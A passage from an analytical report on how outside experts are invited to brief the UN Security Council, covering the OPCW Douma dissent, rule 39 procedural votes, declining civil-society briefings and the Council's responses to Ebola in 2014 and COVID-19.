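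*Cartas idénticas de fecha 4 febrero de 2020 dirigidas al Secretario General* (Nebenzia, 2020), a set of documents the UN circulated at Nebenzia's request, includes Henderson's longer written statement. In it, he said he tried to submit his assessment in February 2019, but the team leader would not take it, so he left it in the OPCW's secure archive. He said a senior manager ordered staff to remove it along with "all traces" of its delivery, and the final report came out the next evening. When he complained, he said, colleagues sympathised but gave reasons not to act, including that it would "play into the Russian narrative".

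Henderson conceded that he might be wrong. He wanted the three outside experts the OPCW had consulted to defend their work in a technical forum while he defended his. If they still disagreed, a panel of impartial specialists acceptable to both sides would decide.

The engineer asked for peer review, but his fellow speakers said the matter was settled. Shulgin called the final report a forgery, and Grigoriev said that his interviews with over 300 people gave "undisputable proof" that nobody had used chemical weapons in Douma.

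*Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* (Masterson, 2020) reports that the United States objected "categorically" to what it called a blatant attempt to weaken the OPCW's credibility. According to Russia's own summary of the meeting, 22 delegations spoke. They expressed support for the OPCW, some worried about the leaks, and a number dismissed the subject as disinformation. The summary mentions no discussion of Henderson's calculations.

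The OPCW replied on 6 February with the results of an inquiry into the leaks. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) states that Henderson was not a member of the fact-finding mission and played only a "minor supporting role". The investigators found that he had given confidential files to university professors who helped with his study, but did not find enough evidence that he had put the paper online. He refused to cooperate with them.

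The two accounts conflict on whether Henderson was a member of the mission. He wrote that the official notice of his deployment named him as one. The OPCW agreed that he had accompanied the mission to some sites, taken measurements and helped to process the cylinders, so he clearly had first-hand knowledge. The OPCW's stronger point was that he had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' assessments, and that the mission did most of its analysis after he had stopped supporting it.

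None of this settled whether his engineering was right. OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias called the dissenters' conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong", but the inquiry was about confidentiality. A separate UK government statement, *Supporting the OPCW in its work to investigate chemical weapons use*, said that a range of views inside the organisation was normal and that OPCW staff had weighed them all. That is a reasonable defence, but an outsider could not check it without seeing the arguments.

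The detailed answer came three years later, in January 2023, when the OPCW team with the power to name perpetrators concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people. The investigators drew on 66 witness statements, data on 70 samples and computer models of the cylinders' fall (OPCW, 2023). Syria refused to let them visit the sites. They also examined the alternative scenarios that Syria and other states had suggested, but found no concrete information to support any of them.

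New Lines Magazine's *A Notorious Syria Conspiracy Theory Is Definitively Debunked*, an openly partisan but specific article, compares the investigators' reasoning with Henderson's. Henderson had calculated that a cylinder dropped from more than about 500 metres would have gone right through the concrete on which one of the two cylinders lay. The investigators replied that this only showed it had fallen from a lower height. Henderson had also argued that the other cylinder was too big for the hole in the roof above it. The investigators found that it could have fitted through at a nearly horizontal angle, and that it was too big only if its flimsy fins, which had bent on impact, were counted.

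The evidence now strongly suggests that Henderson was wrong about the cylinders, but the diplomats at the January 2020 meeting could not have known that from what they heard. None of the speakers defended the OPCW's analysis, and few Council diplomats could have judged it themselves. Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical weapons researcher, told Masterson that Russia's campaign had made little headway at the OPCW because most delegates there knew the subject well. In New York, Russia could present its case to diplomats with less expertise.

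Members seem to have judged the dissent mainly by who was presenting it. They had good reason to distrust Russia, and in this case their distrust led them to the right side. But they would have reacted the same way to an engineer who was correct. An AI researcher who disputed a company's account of an accident would have the same problem if a rival of the company's home country convened the meeting. The OPCW's managers also made Russia's job easier by not answering Henderson's paper in writing in 2019. A written answer would have left fewer open questions for Russia to hold a meeting about.

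In September 2020 Russia and China held another Arria-formula meeting on chemical weapons in Syria. The British ambassador Jonathan Allen complained that Russia had named its speakers only on the day of the meeting. In *Protecting the nonproliferation regime*, Allen said the earlier dissenters "could not accept that their views were not backed by the evidence".

In October Russia tried to bring the first head of the OPCW, José Bustani, into a formal meeting. The United Kingdom and several other members objected, according to the United Nations, and the invitation went to a vote. It needed nine votes. Allen noted in *Addressing chemical weapons use in Syria and non-compliance of Security Council resolutions* that it received three, including Russia's own. The informal meetings had given Russia publicity but hardly any new support in the Council. UN News reported in *‘Reasonable grounds’ to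 believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* that Arias presented the findings against Syria at a Council meeting in 2023.

### Proposals for repair

Shulgin proposed settling the Douma dispute by having everyone who had worked on the investigation brief OPCW member states together and reach a consensus. Al-bab objected that those states had already taken sides over Syria, so the briefing would probably make the dispute more political. Henderson's idea of a specialist panel was better because engineers would have judged the engineering questions. But someone would have had to choose specialists acceptable to both sides, and the OPCW would have had to reopen a finished report at the request of Henderson, whom it had suspended.

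Security Council Report suggested in 2021 that members hold more closed Arria-formula meetings if they want frank conversation. It also reported that many members find the format most useful when it fills a gap that no other kind of meeting can. Arria defends open meetings because they let the whole world listen. Both arguments are reasonable, but a convenor who wants an audience will hold an open meeting, so the suggestion mainly helps convenors who were already trying to inform their colleagues.

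Some diplomats hoped that the end of online meetings would solve the problem, because meeting in person takes more work. There were fewer meetings in 2024 than in 2020, but Russia kept convening them and accounted for more than a third of those held in 2025 up to 5 August.

Stricter standards for speakers would be harder to agree on. Western diplomats told PassBlue that some of Russia's guests were conspiracy theorists or under sanctions. Polyanskiy replied that Russia did not dispute other members' right to invite whom they liked and expected the same in return. Arria thinks that filling a meeting with supporters of one's own view is not "the proper thing to do", but he accepts that members will do it. The members that refused to hear Zeid at a formal meeting in 2018 could also use a power to reject speakers to keep out someone like him.

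A smaller change could address Allen's complaint about late notice. Convenors could give diplomats the participants' names and a written version of any technical claim a few days before the meeting, so that the diplomats could ask their own governments' specialists to look at it. This needs no new rule, since the 2006 understanding already asks convenors to name participants ahead of time. The convenor could also invite someone who disagrees with the main speaker. Russia, for example, could have invited the experts who contradicted Henderson.

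## How an outside expert is invited to a formal Council meeting

The Security Council as a whole invites outside experts to its formal meetings, so most members must support an invitation or at least not object to it. The convenor of an Arria-formula meeting can invite anyone it likes.

In return, the expert gets a more official hearing. The UN publishes a full transcript of every public formal meeting, and all fifteen members take part, whereas they can skip an Arria-formula meeting. The briefing also falls under an item on the Council's agenda, which members can use to discuss the subject again. This helps less with a new subject, because members tend to discuss new subjects under a general item. In late 2025, they held a meeting on AI under "maintenance of international peace and security", an item they also used for the future of peace operations, according to the NGO Working Group on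 Women, Peace and Security's *Women civil society at the UN Security Council (September–December 2025)*.

### Rule 39 and the people it covers

Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure lets it invite Secretariat staff or "other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose", to inform it or help it in some other way with subjects it is responsible for. Governments outside the Council are invited under rule 37.

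Sievers and Daws (2023) point out in *Council's fourth ever vote under Rule 39 rejects a briefer on Ukraine* that competence is the only test in rule 39. Charity workers, professors and company executives can therefore speak as "other persons".

For decades members used the rule less generously. In 1992, the year of the first Arria-formula meeting, some of them objected to hearing the UN's own human rights investigators, Max van der Stoel on Iraq and Tadeusz Mazowiecki on the former Yugoslavia. The first UN High Commissioner for Human Rights took office in April 1994, but no High Commissioner addressed a formal meeting until September 1999. Security Council Report credits this to lobbying by several Council members, human rights organisations and, above all, Secretary-General Kofi Annan.

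Council members accepted NGO speakers more gradually. In resolution 2242 of 2015, the Council stated its intention to invite civil society speakers to meetings on particular countries as well as on broad themes. Germany invited so many during its presidencies in April 2019 and July 2020 that a Chinese diplomat hinted at doubts about their quality, according to German Practice in International Law's *Blocking and inviting civil society briefers to the UN Security Council*. Businesspeople have been invited too, including a woman from the Central African Republic who briefed the Council on behalf of the private sector in February 2025, under China's presidency.

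### From a name to an invitation

The Council presidency usually proposes the briefers, though a member that requests a meeting can suggest its own. The presidency then consults the other members through their political coordinators, the diplomats who handle each mission's daily Council business.

Persuading Council members to agree to an invitation can take patience. During its presidency in November 2009, Austria wanted Navi Pillay, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, to speak at a debate on protecting civilians. Members had stopped inviting the High Commissioner to these debates, and Austria's ambassador persuaded them in long private talks. Austria did the same for the next debate, in July 2010. Members agreed much more easily in November 2010, and the invitation became routine for several years.

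Private agreement does not bind anyone, however, so an expert cannot be sure of speaking until the meeting has started. Sievers and Daws (2024), in *Two procedural votes on the agenda during March 2024*, explain that the Council can take formal decisions only at a formal meeting, and that a member may change its mind after supporting a request.

The president first presents the agenda, then invites any states from outside the Council, and finally proposes the briefers by name. If nobody objects, the president treats the silence as consent and the invitation stands. This normally takes a few moments.

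Council members who object to a speaker can keep them out only by forcing a procedural vote in which the invitation gets fewer than nine votes. In 1992 the president simply noted the objections to van der Stoel and Mazowiecki, and both men gave their briefings.

When opponents object to an expert depends on who else is speaking. If the expert is one of several briefers, opponents wait until the president proposes the name, and if they win the vote, the meeting continues without that expert. If the expert is the only briefer, they object to the agenda, because the meeting would be pointless without the speaker, and if they win, it doesn't take place. A cautious president would probably add a UN official whom nobody wants to keep out.

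### Counting to nine

No state can veto an invitation, but it needs nine votes from the fifteen members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The following results come from Security Council Report's *The Procedural Vote from 1992 on*, except the last, which comes from Sievers and Daws (2025), *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*.

| Proposed speaker | Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
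|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, on Syria* | March 2018 | 8 | 4 | 3 | Refused |
| Chair of a UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar* | October 2018 | 9 | 3 | 3 | Heard |
| Elena Kravchenko, from a breakaway region of Ukraine | October 2018 | 1 | 7 | 7 | Refused |
| José Bustani, former head of the OPCW | October 2020 | 3 | 6 | 6 | Refused |
| Daria Morozova, from a breakaway region of Ukraine | March 2023 | 4 | 8 | 3 | Refused |
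| Archbishop Gideon, on religion in Ukraine | July 2023 | 3 | 0 | 12 | Refused |
| Raed Al Saleh, head of a Syrian rescue group | December 2024 | 11 | 2 | 2 | Heard |

*Members voted on the agenda, because this was the only speaker.

Archbishop Gideon could not speak, even though nobody voted against him. This voting rule suits governments that want to keep someone out without openly opposing them.

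It also makes the wording of the question important. When the United Kingdom objected to Bustani, China proposed a vote on the British objection instead of on the invitation. The objectors would then have needed nine votes to keep him out, and they had six. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer*, argue that China's proposal was invalid because rule 39 requires the Council to decide to invite someone. Russia, which held the presidency, eventually put the invitation to a vote, and it failed.

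By August 2025, Council members had voted on a rule 39 invitation only six times, once in 1981 and then on the last five occasions without an asterisk in the table. Presidents probably drop many contested names before a meeting, without any public record.

These disputes are rarely about expertise. The United Kingdom came closest to questioning it when it said that Bustani had left the OPCW long before the organisation dealt with Syria. Members who rejected Morozova objected to her official title, because they did not want to seem to recognise the Donetsk People's Republic. Russia offered to have her speak in a personal capacity, which satisfied Ghana but not Ecuador. Sievers and Daws call the distinction between personal and official capacity political, since rule 39 does not contain it. Members might have a similar argument about whether an AI researcher was speaking as a scientist or for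 a company.

### The day the Council refused to hear Zeid

In March 2018 Syrian government forces were attacking Eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus, and thousands of civilians were leaving. France asked for a public meeting at which Zeid, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, would brief the Council on Syria. The Netherlands, which held the presidency, backed the request, as did Peru, Poland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

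Russia told its colleagues on Friday 16 March that it opposed the meeting due on Monday. On Monday, Security Council Report wrote that the opponents did not seem to have the votes to prevent it.

The meeting opened under a general agenda item, "The situation in the Middle East". Russia's representative noted that the meeting was not in the month's programme of work and asked what members were supposed to discuss. France's representative answered that the Council needed all the information it could get about the crises it dealt with, including on human rights. Russia's representative replied that human rights were a matter for the Human Rights Council in Geneva, and that Zeid's presence in New York was no reason to hear him. China's representative agreed, saying that such discussions would erode the work of other UN bodies.

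These were weak arguments. *Procedural vote blocks briefing in formal Council meeting* (Sievers and Daws, 2018) notes that the programme of work does not bind the Council, which adds meetings to it every month. High Commissioners had been briefing Council members for almost twenty years, and members had invited them 17 times in 2015 alone. Pillay had briefed members on Syria five times in closed consultations. In 2014 the Council had unanimously adopted a resolution recognising the value of such briefings. But the Council has never set criteria for what makes a meeting valid, so each member was free to ignore these points.

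The agenda fell one vote short, with support from Kuwait and the seven members that had asked for the meeting. Three African members, including Côte d'Ivoire, abstained, and a vote in favour from any one of them would have allowed the meeting to continue. The president closed the meeting at 3.33 p.m., after fourteen minutes. According to the UN's summary, the Council had last rejected an agenda in this way in 1962, over a complaint from Cuba.

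At the Arria-formula meeting later that afternoon, Zeid told all fifteen members that the war showed "absolute disregard for even the most minimal standards of principle and law", Tadros reported. He reached his whole intended audience, but his remarks did not enter the official record. Russia had also shown that it could keep the subject out of the chamber.

The vote on Myanmar that October passed by the narrowest possible margin. This time nine members had signed the request. Bolivia, China, Equatorial Guinea and Russia objected in a letter six days before the meeting, but the same eight members that had supported Zeid voted in favour, and so did Côte d'Ivoire, the elected member whose vote made the difference. Sievers and Daws found that, of all 32 procedural votes between 2000 and August 2025, only the one on Zeid had an outcome that was hard to predict. A state that wants the Council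 to hear an expert should therefore count its votes first, and get nine signatures if it can.

### Two recent disputes

Russia asked for a meeting on 26 July 2023 about Ukraine's treatment of the Ukrainian Orthodox Church. It proposed as speakers a UN official and two Ukrainians, Archbishop Gideon and the writer Yan Taksyur, whom a Ukrainian court had sentenced to prison. The United Kingdom, which held the presidency, consulted the other members and then told Russia that there was time for only one of the Ukrainians and that the other could send a written statement.

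At the meeting, Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy protested that the United Kingdom had made this decision alone. The Council's president, James Kariuki of the United Kingdom, answered that the presidency had already accommodated five speakers from outside the UN at Russia's request, according to the UN's *Over 115 Holy Sites Damaged in Ukraine Since Start of Russian Invasion*. Polyanskiy replied that there was no quota for civil society speakers, and demanded the vote that Gideon lost. Taksyur spoke by video. Both diplomats had a point. The Council's schedule was tight, but lack of time is also a convenient excuse for a president who wants to drop a speaker without calling the speaker incompetent.

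Algeria, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone requested a meeting on Syria in December 2024, with support from China and Russia. The United States, which held the presidency, added Raed Al Saleh, director of the Syrian rescue organisation the White Helmets, to the list of speakers. Russia complained that the United States had consulted nobody, and accused the White Helmets of faking evidence against the Syrian government. Eleven members voted to hear him, although two of the four that had requested the meeting, Algeria and Mozambique, abstained. The Council had rejected the proposed speaker in all five earlier votes on a rule 39 invitation.

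Holding the presidency helps, since the president draws up the list and runs the consultations, but it does not guarantee success. Russia was president when it failed to get Bustani invited, and it complained, correctly, that the Council had never before turned down a president's proposed briefer.

Russia then read Bustani's remarks aloud as part of its own national statement, so they entered the official record anyway. France called this an abuse of the presidency, but any member can quote an absent expert. In February 2023, when a Somali women's representative could not safely appear, Malta circulated a statement to Council members on behalf of her network. It would help an expert with an urgent warning to have a short written version ready for a friendly delegation.

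### Fewer speakers from civil society

The NGO Working Group on Women, Peace and Security publishes the most detailed figures on outside speakers. It counts only women, and leaves out politicians, religious leaders, celebrities and people from companies. The figures below come from its 2025 review, its *Women civil society at the UN Security Council (January-April 2026)* (2026), and Fessatidis (2024), in *Protecting Participation*.

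| Period | Briefings by women from civil society |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 28 |
| 2021 | 62 |
| 2022 | 56 |
| 2023 | 45 |
| 2024 | 55 |
| 2025 | 31 |
| January to April 2026 | 5 |

The figure for early 2026 is half what it was in the same months of 2025. These speakers are a small share of the people who brief the Council. The United Nations counted 162 women among the 373 people invited under rule 39 in 2025, so about one in five of those women came from civil society as the group defines it.

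The group attributes the recent fall to US travel restrictions, worries about speakers' safety and bad relations between Council members. Fessatidis gave similar political and safety reasons for the decline after 2021, and added that some members had stopped making an effort. When the UN closes a peacekeeping mission, as it did in Mali in 2023, the Council stops meeting regularly on that country, so local speakers lose their usual opportunity to address it.

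Invitations depend a lot on which country holds the presidency. In 2024 the Council heard from eight women in April under Malta, eight in September under Slovenia, ten in October under Switzerland and eleven in December under the United States. In 2025 it never heard from more than four in a month. Ten of the fifteen members that year had signed a set of commitments to invite women from civil society, and 87% of the briefings took place under a signatory's presidency. An expert from outside government should probably check the calendar of presidencies first.

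### Visas, video and vetting

Most formal meetings take place in New York, so a speaker who wants to appear in person has to enter the United States. In June 2025 the US government suspended entry for nationals of several countries that the Council regularly discusses, including Afghanistan, Haiti, Myanmar and Sudan. By January 2026 the suspension also covered nationals of Iran, Mali, South Sudan and Syria, and holders of Palestinian passports. In May 2026 Russia said that the United States had refused a visa to a deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, who was due to attend a Council meeting, according to Daily Sabah's *Russia slams US for violating UN obligations over denied visa* (2026).

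Speakers can get round this by briefing over video. Women from civil society gave 32% of their briefings by video in 2025, and two of their five in early 2026. Members can object to the video link as well as to the speaker. Russia objected to the link in August 2022, when Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, wanted to address the Council from Kyiv, but it lost the vote by thirteen to one, with China abstaining. Speakers on video miss the conversations with diplomats before and after the meeting, which may matter more than the speech if the subject is technical.

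The private vetting of names is harder to bypass. Fessatidis writes that members increasingly pick speakers who share their views or seem unlikely to upset anyone. They also invite people who have briefed the Council before. This favours well-known experts over the person who discovered a problem.

Vetting also doesn't ensure that speakers know the subject. In the two and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Council heard at least 30 briefers invited by Russia, many of them at meetings about Western weapons or the explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines. According to Fessatidis, many had no particular expertise on Ukraine or on peace and security. She has a stake in who gets chosen, because she works for an organisation that helps women from conflict zones to brief the Council. But her complaint is consistent with the votes described above,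 in which members argued mostly about politics.

### Reprisals

Aminata Cheick Dicko, a Malian activist, briefed the Council in January 2023. Mali's foreign minister then publicly questioned her credibility, the army filed a complaint accusing her of defamation and high treason, and people threatened her life on social media. Council members discussed the case in a closed meeting. In September 2024 Yuli Novak, the head of the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, criticised Israel's conduct in Gaza. Israel's ambassador accused her of "spreading lies", and within days Israeli lawmakers called for her to be stripped of her citizenship, imprisoned for life or executed.

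These cases are unusual mainly because they were so public. UN Women, the UN's agency for women's rights, surveyed women from civil society who had briefed the Council in 2023, and 5 of the 23 who answered reported reprisals. The sample is small, and Fessatidis thinks the true figure is higher because victims are afraid to report. The NGO Working Group has also seen security forces detain speakers, and has seen attackers target their families and abduct their staff.

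When a speaker might be in danger, governments and UN officials have sometimes cancelled the briefing at the last minute or invited someone from another country instead. Fessatidis argues that this caution, though well meant, excludes speakers when governments should be managing the risks. She wants missions to assess the risks beforehand with UN agencies and civil society groups, set aside money for protection and check on the speaker afterwards. Security Council Report (2025) suggests closed Arria-formula meetings as a more private way to hear from civil society, though they leave no public record of what the speaker says.

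An engineer from an AI company would more likely face dismissal or a lawsuit than arrest. Diplomats have little experience protecting speakers from their employers, so the engineer should talk to a lawyer before agreeing to appear.

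## When a warning from the field led the Council to act: Ebola in 2014

On 18 September 2014 Jackson Naimah, a physician's assistant, spoke to the Security Council by video from Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. He led a team at a treatment centre for Ebola, a viral disease that was killing about half of the people known to have caught it. The Council unanimously adopted a resolution on the epidemic that afternoon.

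Naimah worked for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), a medical charity that had been warning about Ebola since March. MSF was right and the danger was growing fast, so the case is a good test of whether a warning from outside government can lead the Council to act.

### The warnings, March to August

On 14 March 2014 MSF's Geneva office heard of a "mysterious disease" in Guinea. Michel Van Herp, an MSF epidemiologist, read the medical report and noticed that patients had hiccups, which are typical of Ebola. Nobody had seen Ebola in that region before. A European laboratory confirmed the virus on 21 March, and Guinea declared an outbreak the next day, according to MSF's *Pushed to the Limit and Beyond* (2015), the charity's review of its first year fighting the epidemic.

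On 31 March MSF called the outbreak "unprecedented". There were still few cases, but they were far apart, and one was in Guinea's capital, 650 kilometres from the first treatment site. A day later the chief spokesperson of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, disputed the claim, saying the virus was behaving much as it had in the past. MSF interpreted the limited early evidence better than WHO did.

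Then cases fell in Guinea and Liberia, and in May MSF moved its team out of Liberia. Guinean media reported that the country's president had accused MSF of spreading panic to raise money. Meanwhile the virus was spreading undetected in Sierra Leone, which confirmed its first case on 26 May.

On 20 June, Bart Janssens, MSF's director of operations, said the epidemic was "totally out of control" (Dilorenzo, *Doctors Without Borders*, Associated Press, 2014). MSF's review dates this warning to 21 June. The charity had found patients in more than 60 places and could no longer send teams to new ones. WHO had counted 528 cases and 337 deaths. In its public statement at the time, *Ebola in West Africa*, MSF called on WHO and governments in the region to provide trained medical staff and do more to trace people who had been in contact with patients.

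The appeal had almost no effect, and Janssens later compared it to "shouting into a desert". Officials in Guinea and Sierra Leone, including some from WHO, insisted that the epidemic was under control. In June, Sierra Leone's government told WHO to report only laboratory-confirmed deaths, which made the toll look smaller.

Much of this account comes from MSF, which had an interest in how people remembered the crisis. When MSF published its review, it and WHO argued publicly over who was to blame for the slow response, according to Medical Xpress' *MSF and WHO trade blame over slow global Ebola response* (2015). MSF admitted that it should have mobilised faster. WHO came to agree with MSF on the main point, and on 8 August 2014 it declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest level of alert. More than 1,000 people had died by then.

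### How Ebola reached the Council

The Council first discussed the epidemic on 8 July, at a routine meeting on West Africa. Members expressed "deep concern" in a press statement that also covered other subjects. According to Security Council Report's *October 2014 Monthly Forecast* (2014), the outbreak was still widely seen as a health problem rather than a security problem.

Events in Liberia changed that. The UN had a peacekeeping mission there whose mandate was about to expire. On 16 August protesters overran an isolation centre in Monrovia, and 17 patients escaped. The government then quarantined West Point, a slum of about 70,000 people, and a boy died when residents clashed with security forces. Some countries that supplied peacekeepers talked about bringing them home. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, had recommended in mid-August that the mission keep shrinking, but on 28 August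 he asked the Council to extend it for three months instead. The next day the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to him asking for urgent intervention and a UN resolution.

On 2 September MSF's international president, Joanne Liu, addressed UN member states in New York at an open briefing organised by the UN, not a Council meeting. In *MSF International President United Nations Special Briefing on Ebola*, she asked governments to send civilian and military teams trained to contain biological hazards. She wanted more isolation centres, mobile laboratories, flights for staff and equipment, and field hospitals for infected medical workers. MSF normally keeps its distance from armies, and it had first sought the agreement of the three countries' leaders.

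A week later, Council members held closed consultations on Liberia. Samantha Power, the US ambassador and the Council's president that month, suggested an emergency meeting on Ebola. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Meeting and Resolution on Ebola Crisis* (2014), the United States circulated a draft resolution late on 15 September, and members negotiated it the next day. On 17 September the United States put it under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a member objects by a deadline. The Council adopted it on 18 September.

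| Event in 2014 | Date | Days since MSF's June warning |
|---|---|---|
| MSF says the epidemic is out of control | 20 June | 0 |
| Council press statement mentions Ebola | 9 July | 19 |
| WHO declares an emergency | 8 August | 49 |
| Liu appeals to UN member states | 2 September | 74 |
| Power proposes a Council meeting | 9 September | 81 |
| United States announces 3,000 troops | 16 September | 88 |
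| Council meets and adopts resolution 2177 | 18 September | 90 |
| First US military planeload of hospital equipment due in Liberia | 19 September | 91 |
| Advance team of the new UN mission due | By 30 September | 102 |

MSF did not ask for a Council meeting in June, so it would be unfair to blame the Council for all 90 days between MSF's statement and the meeting. The Council met only 16 days after Liu's appeal and nine days after Power's proposal, which is fast for diplomats. But the number of cases was doubling about every three weeks, so even 16 days was most of a doubling period. By 16 September WHO had counted 4,985 cases, more than nine times as many as in MSF's June statement.

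### Naimah's briefing and resolution 2177

The Council invited Naimah under rule 39. He spoke after Ban, UN Ebola coordinator David Nabarro and WHO head Margaret Chan. Nabarro had already shown members a graph of the epidemic's growth and said the response needed to be 20 times larger.

In *Statement to the United Nations Security Council Emergency session on Ebola*, Naimah said that his niece and his cousin, both nurses, had died in July. In the week of the session, while eating lunch outside the treatment centre, he had seen a boy come to the gate with blood around his mouth. The boy's father had died of Ebola a week earlier. The centre had no bed for the boy, so he turned back towards the town, and Naimah thought he would take a taxi home and infect his family.

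He also asked for helicopters, treatment centres, beds and expert staff, as well as soap, water and buckets, which some homes in Monrovia still lacked. Diplomats did not need medical training to understand these requests. Power, who spoke later, appealed for everything from health centres to buckets, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014).

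In resolution 2177 the Council found that the outbreak in Africa had reached an "unprecedented extent" and was therefore a threat to international peace and security. It had never before called an epidemic such a threat. In 2000 it had said only that HIV/AIDS, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". Russia had doubts about the stronger wording, and negotiators addressed them by adding the words "in Africa".

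The finding sounds more forceful than the rest of the text. The Council called on states to send medical teams, supplies and aircraft, and to lift travel restrictions that were isolating the three countries, but it did not oblige them to do so. It also encouraged WHO to strengthen its leadership. The Council did not act under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers sanctions and force. The word "decides" appears only once in the numbered paragraphs, where the Council "decides to remain seized of the matter", that is, to keep the subject under consideration.

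The official draft (UN Security Council, 2014) lists 134 states as co-sponsors, including all fifteen Council members, which was more than any earlier Council resolution had. This showed that hardly any state wanted to oppose the text, but co-sponsoring it did not oblige a state to do anything. Cuba, which was sending 165 doctors and nurses to Sierra Leone, is not on the list.

### How much the briefing caused

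Naimah's briefing cannot have caused the main decisions announced that week, because governments and the Secretary-General had already made them. Members had settled the text of the resolution the day before he spoke. Two days before the speech, US President Barack Obama had announced that he would send 3,000 troops and build treatment centres, as CIDRAP's *US announces surge of aid for West Africa's Ebola epidemic* reported. Naimah welcomed the plan in his speech.

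The new UN mission did not come from the resolution either. Ban told the Council that he was setting up the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), the first UN mission for a health emergency, but he had already decided to do so by the previous day, according to *Identical letters dated 17 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014). Resolution 2177 does not mention UNMEER. The General Assembly welcomed the plan on 19 September in *Measures to contain and combat the recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa* (2014).

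Some accounts confuse this order of events. *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, a history of how governments and health agencies handled Ebola, credits the UN debate with a "galvanising effect" and gives Obama's troops as an example, although he had promised them before the Council met. Its other example, the $5.4 billion in emergency funding that the US Congress had agreed to by the end of the year, is better because it came after the debate. But a case of Ebola diagnosed in Dallas on 30 September probably worried Congress more than a speech to the Council did.

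Liu thought governments began to take Ebola seriously when they realised the virus could cross the ocean. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines*, a study of global health policy, gives the same explanation. MSF's review cites three cases: an American doctor evacuated to the United States, the Dallas patient and a nurse infected in Spain. Only the first came before the Council's meeting, so the other two can't help to explain what governments did in August and September.

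MSF's earlier warnings probably did more than the briefing. On 9 September Liberia's president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, wrote to Obama asking the US to build and run at least one treatment unit in Monrovia. She argued that US civilian and military teams had experience with biological hazards, according to Stabroek News' *Liberian president appeals to Obama for US help to beat Ebola* (2014). Liu had made almost the same argument a week earlier. A letter from one president to another carries more weight than a charity's speech, and Security Council Report describes the US deployment as a response to Liberia's request.

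The Council meeting mainly brought publicity and pledges. The United States had asked states to use it to announce specific contributions, and many of the roughly 45 speakers who followed the briefings did so. Their governments would normally have approved such offers beforehand, so the deadline the meeting set may have mattered more than what anyone said at it.

Promises were also easier to get than the help MSF had asked for. On 16 September, Liu (2014) complained in *MSF President's remarks to the UN Special Briefing on Ebola* that only a few countries had offered hands-on help. Most of the military help arrived in October and November and consisted of logistics, coordination and construction. Few of the new foreign teams treated patients. According to MSF, US helicopters would not even carry laboratory samples. In December, international responders were still trying to deliver what had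 been promised in September, although cases were already falling, partly because people had changed their behaviour and burials had become safer.

Anthony Banbury, the head of UNMEER, was briefing the Council from Ghana by 14 October. *The Ebola Outbreak*, an article on global health governance, cites reviews that found UNMEER brought political and financial support but made the response harder to coordinate.

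### The slower response to COVID-19

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The Security Council first met on it 70 days later, on 9 April, and adopted a resolution 153 days after the declaration, on 1 July. For Ebola, the Council had met and adopted a resolution within 41 days of WHO's declaration.

Some members tried to move faster. Estonia proposed a press statement on 18 March, but China and South Africa questioned whether the pandemic was a matter of international peace and security. France started talks among the permanent members at around the same time, but they stalled because the United States wanted the text to link the virus explicitly to China. On 23 March Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global ceasefire so that countries could fight the disease, and Tunisia drafted a resolution for the elected members in support of his call. Nine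 of the ten elected members then requested the April meeting, a closed video conference at which Guterres called the pandemic a "significant threat" to peace and security.

France and Tunisia merged their drafts later that month. By then the main dispute was about WHO. President Donald Trump had suspended US funding for the agency on 14 April over its handling of the pandemic. China insisted that the resolution mention WHO, and the United States refused. On 7 May the drafters proposed "specialized health agencies" instead, but the United States rejected that too.

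Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020) explains how the drafters solved the problem. The General Assembly had adopted a resolution on 2 April that acknowledged WHO's "crucial role", and the drafters proposed that the Council simply say it had "considered" that resolution. The United States agreed, and then China did. The vote came almost eight weeks after the failed compromise in May.

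All fifteen members voted for resolution 2532, according to Heusgen (2020), who was president of the Council that month. The Council demanded a general ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda, 100 days after Guterres had appealed for a ceasefire, and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. It described the pandemic as "likely to endanger" international peace and security, which is weaker than calling it a threat. A month after the vote, International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council’s Coronavirus Response* (2020) judged that the call for a ceasefire had "fallen flat".

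### Why the Council acted faster on Ebola

The harm from Ebola in 2014 was easier to connect with the Council's work than the harm from COVID-19, because Ebola was causing unrest in a country where the UN had peacekeepers and the Council already had to make a decision about them. Visible harm does not explain the Council's different responses. WHO had counted over 4,000 deaths from COVID-19 by 11 March 2020, more than Ebola had caused when the Council adopted resolution 2177. New York became a centre of the pandemic, and Security Council Report's *Pandemics and Security* (2020) notes that UN headquarters closed on 16 March for all but essential services.

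WHO, a trusted technical agency, helped in 2014, but only once it agreed with MSF. It declared an emergency 49 days after MSF's June warning, more than half of the time between that warning and the Council meeting. After that, no Council member seriously disputed the facts. In 2020 WHO raised the alarm early, but the United States then turned against it, and a dispute over merely mentioning WHO delayed the Council's COVID-19 resolution for weeks.

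MSF's clear requests also made it easier for governments to respond. Governments could offer beds, laboratories or flights without first agreeing on a treaty or a new policy. Guterres's request in 2020 was also clear, and most Council members supported it. Estonia and Germany suggested a short resolution on the ceasefire alone, but the proposal did not advance.

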